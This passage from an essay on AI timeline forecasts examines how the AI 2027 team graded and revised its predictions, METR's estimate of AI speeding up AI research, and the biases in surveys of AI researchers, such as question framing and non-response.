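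Few forecasters publish predictions specific enough to grade, as this team did, but the grade is less convincing because the team gave it to itself. The team also chose which measures to include and dropped some predictions whose dates had passed. A scenario can be right about software and wrong about politics, so an average over both depends on how many predictions of each kind the graders count.

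Three months later the team reversed part of that assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI is now speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. METR said it would not be surprised if the overall pace were actually anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If it were 1.3 times, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

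The team's new dates also depend on the method. Extrapolating from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028. The old model gives a median of February 2027 if the team keeps only the simulated futures in which AI had reached a factor of 1.7. Those futures came from a part of the model the team had considered very unlikely, so they are not a reliable basis for precise dates.

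Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 his median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete 80% of the time from three years to one. The date can therefore move because the forecaster has revised what the target requires, as well as because AI has improved faster than he expected.

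### Who answers, and how organisers put the question

Surveys are good evidence of what a group of researchers believes, and can show how those beliefs change, but they are much weaker evidence that the beliefs are accurate. Building AI systems teaches researchers about current methods but gives them no practice at forecasting events decades away.

Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asks some people for the year when a milestone will be 50% likely, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. Both questions should produce points on the same probability curve, but the answers of people given fixed years tend to imply later dates. That such a small change makes a difference suggests that researchers don't have firm views about the timing.

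The people who reply may not be typical either. An early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom is an extreme case. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the survey's 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, whose participants were also the most eager to answer. Only 29 respondents were among the most cited authors in AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the two general conferences.

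AI Impacts invites everyone who has published at certain venues, but most of them don't reply. For the latest survey it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which it used 1,580. If the 10% who replied gave high-level machine intelligence an average chance of 50% by 2042, and the other 90% would have given it 25%, the average for everyone would be 27.5%. Nobody knows what the others would have said, and they might have given a higher chance than those who replied.

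Portfolio adds that the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. Their views seem to differ from academics'. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Company researchers can see models and internal results that academics can't, but they have chosen to work where people expect rapid progress, and many own shares that would gain from it. Including more of them would make the survey more representative of the field, but not necessarily make its forecast dates more accurate.
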